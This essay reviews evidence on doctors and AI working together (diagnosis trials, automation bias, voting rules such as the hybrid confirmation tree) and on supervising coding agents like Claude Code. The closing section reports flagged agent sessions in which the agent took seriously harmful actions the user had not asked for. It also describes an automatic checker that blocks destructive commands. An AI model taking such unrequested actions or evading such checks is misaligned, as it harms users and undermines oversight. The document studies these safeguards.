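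This is close to what Woods wanted in 1985. The researchers trace the idea of a program that critiques a doctor's plan to two medical systems from 1983. The table provides observability because it shows where the two partners disagree and why. The discussion lets doctors correct the program. In one case, the program had described a patient as feverish, and it revised its account after a doctor pointed out that the patient's temperature was only 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F.

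Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own with doctors who gave theirs first. The second group worked through the case with ordinary resources, recorded their answers, and pasted them into the AI program along with the case. They then revised their answers or left them unchanged. Their first answers were also the baseline for doctors working without AI.

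| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

The 2026 paper reports two scores for the AI alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results section. These are most likely the median and the mean of the same 30 answers, because the discussion gives a median of 89.5% and the 87% is labeled an average in the results section. Both figures were already in the 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, so the difference is not a late correction. The 87% is the better comparison because the doctors' scores are also averages. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored two points below that figure, and those who saw it second scored five points below.

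The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it, but with only 30 AI answers they could easily have missed one. They may also have scored the AI slightly too low, because it suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three. The trial therefore provides no evidence of complementarity, but it does suggest that doctors using an AI can score much closer to the AI alone than they did in the earlier trial, where GPT-4 outscored the doctors using it by 16 points.

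It is harder to tell which part of the design helped. A third of the doctors in the AI-second group never wrote anything to the program beyond the required input, yet all of them changed some answers after reading its output. In 10% of that group's cases, the program failed to show the table. No group in this trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and the doctors had more experience with chatbots than those in 2023. Some of the improvement may also have come from making sure the AI saw all the facts, since Everett and colleagues had every doctor paste the full case into the program, whereas doctors in the earlier trial could use ChatGPT however they liked.

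Much of the gain came from avoiding very poor answers, so the averages may understate the benefit. But nearly all the doctors reported that the AI's recommendations made them more confident, which is good only if they can tell when the recommendations are wrong.

### Whether the doctor should go first

Designers often recommend that people form their own view before seeing the machine's, so that they keep thinking for themselves. Two results from this trial complicate this advice.

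Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, a difference of about a third of a point out of four. The size of this advantage is very uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 16 percentage points and this was one of several secondary comparisons. Total scores did not clearly differ between the two groups.

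This fits the flight-planning experiment, in which an early suggestion helped pilots when it was good and hurt them when it was poor. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more persuasive when doctors see its answer before settling on their own. Being easily persuaded is an advantage if the adviser is usually right, as GPT-4 was on these cases.

The doctors who went first changed their minds, mostly for the better. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Altogether they gained 102 points and lost 13. They might have gained more by deferring to the AI more often, but this would also have exposed them to more of its mistakes.

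The second result suggests that the AI's analysis was not independent of the doctor's. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received the case and the answers together. In a sample of 29 cases from the AI-second group, its analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%). When it analysed the same cases without the answers, it included all three of the matched doctor's diagnoses in only one (3%). The overlap in recommended next steps was 52% with the answers and 24% without them.

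The researchers made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and it covers just two of the six cases, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Repeating the doctor's ideas may not have made the AI's answers worse, since the program listed five diagnoses and had room to add hers to its own. But a second opinion is useful largely because it can differ from the first. A doctor who sees the AI repeat all three of her diagnoses may take this as confirmation, even though the program has partly copied her.

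So letting the doctor go first keeps the doctor's diagnosis independent but lets the doctor's answers influence the model's. This is easy to fix by giving the model the case in a fresh session, without the doctor's answers, and comparing the two diagnoses only when both are complete. Software could then combine them by a fixed rule instead of leaving that to a conversation.

### When the advice is wrong

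*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, whereas the workflow trial relied on the mistakes GPT-4 happened to make. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had six written cases and could consult or ignore the recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

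Doctors who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, which means many doctors took bad advice even though reading it was optional.

The 73.3% is an average over all six cases. If the errors did not lower the doctors' scores on the three cases without errors, the doctors must have scored only about 62% on the three with errors. Their training in AI was evidently not enough to protect them from the errors.

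But ChatGPT's real advice was not seriously wrong in half of such cases, and the trial had no group of doctors working without AI. We can use figures from the other trials to compare the possible benefit and danger. Suppose doctors score 75% unaided, 85% with sound advice and 62% with seriously wrong advice. Advice then raises the average score as long as it is seriously wrong in fewer than 43% of cases. If each point lost to bad advice matters ten times as much as a point gained from good advice, the limit drops to about 7%. These figures come from different doctors and cases, so we can conclude only that the net effect depends heavily on how often and how badly the machine fails.

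Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

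*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the planted-error trial, tested a warning with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark results and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and numerical rating. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

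The traffic light gives the kind of warning that the Basic Compact calls for. Because other models produced it, it didn't depend on the adviser detecting its own mistake. But such warnings may be harder to produce in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes an error on its own, other models trained on similar material may make the same one.

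### Dividing up the mammograms

Radiologists in Sweden used AI differently in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-scoring examinations and two read the high-scoring ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

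Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The trial shows that radiologists working with AI can do better than radiologists alone. It cannot show complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The design does avoid some of the problems in the diagnosis trials, because the software was used mainly to select the mammograms that would benefit most from a second reader. Most of its influence therefore did not depend on a doctor choosing between two finished answers. But a misleading score could still leave a cancer with only one reader, so the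 design moves the risk of overreliance from the individual doctor to the rule that assigns readers.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

To catch a machine's mistakes, doctors have to stay good at the work, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel.

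The centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

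This part of the research was observational, so changes at the centres other than the AI could have caused the six-point drop in three months. Critics such as Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier or more tired doctors might miss more growths. Three months also seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose so much skill.

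Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, which is also below the rate from before the AI arrived. The doctors might have lost more skill than the software could make up for, but a change in workload or in the mix of patients would explain both declines more simply. The study is weak evidence for how much skill doctors lose, but it is a good reason to run a longer one that follows the same doctors and accounts for their workload.

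The possibility complicates the advantage of showing the AI's opinion first. A one-hour session cannot show how five years of starting every case from a machine's list of diagnoses affects a young doctor. A hospital might accept slightly lower scores today in return for doctors who can still work through a case when the system is down or wrong. How much lower depends on how often it will need those doctors, and people disagree about how often that will be.

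### The argument for AI alone

In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that medicine will soon need doctors much less for some kinds of work. They consider five tasks that depend mainly on thinking: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They contend that AI already matches or beats doctors at all five. Where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they expect it to beat doctors working with AI too. They also expect the gap to widen, because models are improving while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. They think AI will probably be ready to do some of this work by itself by 2030.

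Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence behind the first step:

- AMIE, a Google system, took part in 159 simulated consultations. Expert judges rated it favourably on eliciting the patient's complaint in 97% of them, against 50% for doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine doctors managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
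- A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did in 56 difficult cases, with testing costs about 19% lower.
- In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Those under ordinary care took more than 56.

The doctors in the Microsoft study were at a disadvantage because they couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they normally could with a difficult case. The insulin trial involved real patients, but adjusting a dose towards a known target is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

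epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all the models have since been superseded. This mostly favours the essay, because if an old model beat doctors at a task, a newer one will probably beat them too, whereas an old model's loss is weak evidence about its successors. The essay sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Two of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

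The second step, that adding a doctor makes a better machine worse, relies on the average across many tasks, on the 2023 diagnosis trial, and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. The workflow trial weakens this step but does not overturn it. The losses there were two and five points, and may have been zero. On that evidence, a badly designed collaboration loses much of the machine's benefit, but a better one loses little accuracy. The doctors did spend over ten minutes on each case, which would be hard to justify if accuracy were the only reason to involve them.

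Emanuel and colleagues attribute the loss partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. But doctors in the planted-error trial trusted bad advice, and another trial found much more overreliance than underreliance. Both faults occur because people are poor at telling which of the machine's answers to accept, so persuading doctors to trust AI more would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

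MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a test in which AI did not outscore doctors. The test used three published cases of rheumatic disease and Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in Europe. The 82 doctors put the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time with the program and 35.0% without it. The program alone also scored 33.3%. Doctors using it took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, and their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. They were overconfident before they used it and more so afterwards. With only three cases, one lucky or unlucky diagnosis could have changed whether the doctors or the program scored higher.

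### Written cases and real patients

Most of these studies use written cases, in which somebody has already gathered the patient's history, examination and test results and left out much of the irrelevant detail. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, agrees that AI will often beat doctors "given a curated set of facts". He had earlier objected that patients usually do not know which facts matter, so a doctor has to draw them out.

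Wachter's evidence was an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when members of the public described a case to it than when it received the written case directly. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in the same piece that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. A participant told that the patient had the worst headache of their life might report a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do. They also cite AMIE's higher ratings for taking a history, and a study of 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned patients and recommended treatment. The doctors who then saw these patients made worse recommendations than the AI, even though they had access to its recommendations.

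The study of online visits is the stronger reply, because the patients were real and the AI gathered the facts itself. It does not show whether doctors spoil good advice, since doctors with access to a recommendation may not have read it. Online visits also do not test everything a doctor can notice in person. Wachter himself now expects AI to learn to build an accurate account of a messy case. If he is right, doctors will be needed to gather the facts only temporarily, at least where a conversation and a few tests can supply those facts.

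Studies that use hospital records get closer to ordinary practice. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, gave a newer OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients at several stages of their care. With only the information available on arrival, it named the right diagnosis or one very close to it about two-thirds of the time, compared with roughly half for two experienced doctors reading the same records. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* quotes the researchers' caution that they tested "only text-based performance". Neither the model nor the doctors in the comparison could see whether a patient looked grey or flinched when someone pressed on the abdomen. The study compared their ability to diagnose from records, which is only part of emergency medicine and depends on someone else examining the patients and writing those records.

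Better diagnostic and treatment decisions may not make patients healthier, either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved how staff documented diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Perhaps diagnosis was not what limited patients' recovery, or staff did not act on the advice. Ranji's lesson from decades of work on healthcare quality is that a measurable step in care can improve without changing the outcome. This applies to doctors' scores as much as to the machine's, so trials need to compare what happens to patients with doctors, AI, and both together.

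### Who answers for the result

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two of the researchers behind the 2023 trial. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue for keeping doctors because a person must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a decision and take responsibility for its outcome, however accurate the AI becomes.

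Parsons and Rodman's argument is strongest for treatment. Of two people with the same cancer, one may want to live as long as possible and the other to have a few good months at home. Neither a diagnosis nor a guideline can settle that choice. It is strictly the patient's, but a doctor can help by explaining the options and noticing what the patient is reluctant to say. Whether an AI could do this as well is partly a question of skill, so the doctor's place in that conversation is less secure than they suggest. Even a more skilled AI would not be accountable as a doctor is, because at present nobody can discipline a program or take away its licence.

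The American Medical Association also wants to keep doctors in charge. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want to be treated by a language model. People may become more willing as they get used to AI. Whyte also rightly says that performing a diagnostic test is only part of practising medicine, but this does not settle who should have the final say on the test.

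Doctors who are accountable for a machine's advice can face the double bind that Woods described. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a doctor the human in the loop when the AI has been right the last 20 times and then goes badly wrong. The doctor has learned to trust the AI but is the one who gets sued for its mistake.

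Medicine does not yet have a rule, like the one in aviation, that moves responsibility along with authority. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that in November the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm from products they require doctors to use.

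Such laws would be fairer to a doctor who reasonably followed bad advice, but they might not protect one who overruled good advice. Agreeing with the machine could then be safer for a doctor's career even when she has grounds for doubt. A law meant to keep doctors in charge would also need to protect doctors who reasonably override the machine.

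## Collecting human and machine judgements separately

In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 repeated many of the doctors' diagnoses because it received them along with the case. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies the hybrid confirmation tree, a method that keeps the two judgements separate. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without the AI's advice.

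The researchers took ten existing datasets in which people had judged cases both with and without AI advice, and calculated what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of unaided people. The data contained 41,809 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). In four datasets, the difference was small or uncertain enough that it might be zero.

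The extra accuracy requires more work, because the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, although the paper's table puts the lowest figure at 20%. The comparison is therefore between one advised person and up to two unaided people, and the researchers did not test how well two advised people would do.

How the tree compares with AI advice also depends on the second person's skill. The tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second person came from the best third of performers, with the largest gain for the weakest first judges. It did one to three points worse than advice when the second person came from the weakest third. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and bring in senior doctors only for the disagreements.

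### Why separate answers did better

The two methods differ only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases.

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People advised by the AI mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. A second person had no earlier answer, and so sided with a correct AI about twice as often. In 100 average cases, the tree gained about eight right answers this way and lost about four that an advised person would have kept by sticking with their first answer.

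The 34% may be slightly too low. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often advice changed minds, and they counted some unclear results as no change. But the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data were similarly reluctant to give up wrong answers.

These figures also help answer Woods's 1985 question about how well people can filter a machine's answers. Advised people accepted contrary advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which is a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.43. Someone with that sensitivity and no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice would judge it correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

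Explanations from the AI did not reliably make people as accurate as the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people saw some form of explanation, and the tree was more accurate in 11. But in three of those 11, people saw the explanation without the AI's answer, so these were hardly tests of advice. The tree was less accurate in three conditions, all of which involved telling fake hotel reviews from real ones. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the second person's judgement was little better than chance.

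The tree's weakness is in catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people working with no AI at all. It still won on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. But if accepting an AI error does more than about two or three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, the same data favour advice. (The range is there because two sets of averages in the paper do not quite match.)

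### When two people should outvote the machine

The tree is a majority vote among two people and a machine that skips the third vote when the first two agree. Suppose each person is right with probability H and the machine with probability M, and that their errors are independent. The tree can then reach the right answer in three ways:

Accuracy = H × M + H × (1 − M) × H + (1 − H) × M × H

In the first term, the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the second person sides with the machine, which is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, the terms are 63%, 4.9% and 18.9%. They add up to 86.8%, which is much higher than one person's accuracy but lower than the machine's.

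The tree's answer differs from the machine's only when both people contradict it. In 10,000 cases, both people are right and the machine wrong in 490, while both people are wrong and the machine right in 810. Letting the people win therefore costs 320 right answers. In general, outvoting the machine helps only if

H² × (1 − M) > (1 − H)² × M

Dividing both sides by (1 − H)² × (1 − M) turns this into a rule about odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The square of one person's odds must exceed the machine's odds. A person who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, and the square is about 5.4. A machine has those odds when it is right about 84.5% of the time.

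| Accuracy of each person | Two people should outvote a machine that is right less than |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52.0% of the time |
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

The rule is a special case of a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush, which *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes. The best way to combine votes from independent judges of known accuracy is to weight each vote by the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so three people who agree and are each right 70% of the time should outvote a machine that is right 90% of the time, but it takes six to outvote a machine that is right 99% of the time.

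Even when two people should not outvote the machine, their disagreement with it is useful. In the 90% example, both people contradict the machine in 13% of cases. The machine is wrong in 38% of those cases, compared with 10% overall, and they include almost half of its errors. An organisation could respond with another test or a closer look, and keep the machine's answer unless that produced evidence against it.

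The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true in cancer screening. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can adjust how readily the AI raises an alarm. If the AI calls every image suspicious, both people have to judge a mole harmless before the tree clears it. If the AI calls none suspicious, both have to judge a mole suspicious before the tree flags it. Settings in between let a clinic choose how many false alarms to accept for each cancer it catches.

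### Shared errors and hard cases

People who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, methods and concepts are common causes of their judgements. Two dermatologists who learned from the same textbook may both misread an unusual melanoma, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

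*The hybrid confirmation tree* models this dependence by having one judge copy another some of the time. Suppose the second person copies the first in half of all cases and is still right 70% of the time overall. Both people are then right in 59.5% of cases and both wrong in 19.5%. If the machine's errors remain independent of theirs, the two people should outvote the machine only when it is right less than 75.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% if they judged independently.

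The results from the ten datasets also suggest shared errors. If errors were independent, the second person would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, but they were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may come from averaging over very different tasks. On those averages, the second person corrected about six AI errors in every 100 cases and overturned about six right answers, which would leave the tree about as accurate as the AI alone.

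Results were less favourable in the companion paper, which used six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than people.

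Knowing which cases are hard can reverse this. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on familiar cases and 50% on unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each, while the machine is right 90% of the time on both. People still average 70%. Using the tree on every case gives 83.6%, which is lower than the 86.8% from the formula because both people tend to fail on the same unfamiliar cases. Using the tree on familiar cases and the machine alone on the rest gives 93.6%. This is better than the machine's 90%, but someone has to be able to sort the cases beforehand.

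It is best when each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a decision-maker can then guarantee a gain from the AI's predictions. The datasets in the companion paper showed the opposite pattern, as people and machines agreed more than their accuracies alone would explain.

### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and models

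Mixed groups did better on open-ended questions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 sets of diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models. The 2,133 written cases came from an online medical training platform. Doctors and models each gave up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Software matched different names for the same disease, then scored each diagnosis by its rank and the past accuracy of its source. Each model had its own weight, and all the doctors shared one.

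The five models combined outscored 85% of the doctors, but adding one doctor's list to any model's list still improved the result. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Models were also more likely to share a wrong first choice with each other than with a doctor.

The number of possible answers helps explain why voting worked better here than in the yes-or-no tasks. If there are only two possible answers, any two judges who are wrong must agree. With thousands of possible diseases, judges who are wrong can name different ones, so agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong answers and errors are independent. If two people who are each right 70% of the time name the same disease and a machine names a different one, the people's answer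 should be preferred unless the machine is right more than about 98.2% of the time. Real mistakes overlap more than this example assumes, because doctors and models tend to choose the same plausible diseases.

The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since surpassed. Adding doctors helped the best model least, so the gain may well be smaller with today's models. The platform's editors may also have picked cases for their teaching value and left out routine and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement they measured is probably an upper bound on what a clinic could expect.

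### What partners lose by not talking

Woods took the distinction between redundant and diverse designs from equipment reliability. Two identical pumps on the same power supply are redundant, and one power cut stops both. Adding a diesel pump makes the design diverse. Woods worried that comparing two separate answers provides only redundancy, but he accepted that this could help with human inconsistency or memory lapses.

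The confirmation tree is redundant in this sense, because every judge does the whole task. It still benefits from diversity to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. In the Max Planck study, a model's mistakes differed more from a person's than from another model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern for panels of three people judging AI behaviour. Errors in a panel's most common answer had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, while the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.60.

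But Woods wanted another kind of diversity, in which partners with different knowledge work out an answer that neither would have reached alone, as in the good advisory sessions he described. Voting can only choose among answers the judges already have. It cannot reveal that they are answering the wrong question, and it gives nobody a chance to correct a misread fact. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a doctor made such a correction when GPT-4 wrongly called a patient feverish.

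Common ground can make partners' errors more alike, since it consists partly of shared beliefs and assumptions. Partners who have to act together, like the drivers in the convoy, need it throughout. Someone whose job is to check the machine is more useful without it, at least until she has given her own answer. A hospital could therefore collect the doctor's and the machine's opinions separately and have the two discuss only the cases where they differ. Their first answers would stay independent, and they could still correct each other, although a doctor who learns which answer is the machine's may defer to it or hold more firmly to her own. Cases where both made the same mistake would still go undiscussed.

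With the tree, overriding the machine also takes two people who reach the same answer independently. This eases the double bind, since nobody has to decide whether to defy a machine that is usually right, and every final answer is one that at least one person reached unaided. But the people in these datasets did not know they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor called in only for disagreements will know that each case is contentious, and may judge it differently.

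## Coding agents and the people who supervise them

A second doctor can judge a photograph of a mole in a minute or two, so a clinic can collect separate answers and compare them. Few organisations can afford to have a second programmer rewrite a program that took an AI several hours. Instead, they rely on someone to supervise the coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out programming work on a computer. Woods's consultant of 1985 handed over one finished answer, but an agent takes dozens of actions before it finishes, so its supervisor can step in at several points.

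### How a coding agent works

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why a discount code sometimes applies twice. A language model reads the request and chooses an action, such as searching the shop's source code for the word "discount". Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then chooses another action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the program. This repeats until the model treats the job as finished, stops to ask a question, or is interrupted.

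The owner sets the task and may review a plan before the work starts. She may have to approve individual commands, she can interrupt at any time, and she can review the changed code before customers use it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how people and the agent divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction.

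### What agents do well and badly

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI models for the evaluation group METR by how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, the models can complete in half of their attempts. That length was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

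The same models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. But they are improving quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's marking scheme, while the best models in a paper published three weeks earlier averaged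 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

A better agent also seems to help people achieve more. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those working with the newer of two models took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight.

### Approving commands one at a time

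By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company changed the default on most of its subscription plans, so that a second program now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

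Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. An attentive user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

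Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the program would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the program alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the program caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they were least useful where the program failed. They would have had to read every request to catch those six extra commands.

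These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner with a live website. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the change, since people get more work out of an agent they don't have to watch. The company gives no overall figure for how often the program blocks harmless commands, and Woods's test depends on that as well as on the errors caught. But the testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the program's rate did not change.

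Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automatic check. Users chose which arrangement to use, so differences in their projects may explain some of the gap.

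After the checker blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People are left with the cases the agent and the checker could not resolve, as Bainbridge described in control rooms. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

### How supervision changes with experience

Many people had already stopped approving every step before the default changed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

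Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. Part of the increase is almost automatic, because someone who approves every command can redirect the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt. Although the rates don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments, they show that directability remains useful after people stop directing the agent at every step.

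The reasons for stopping are also informative, although Claude itself sorted them into categories. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Much of this exchange is coordination that people would need even if the agent never wrote faulty code.

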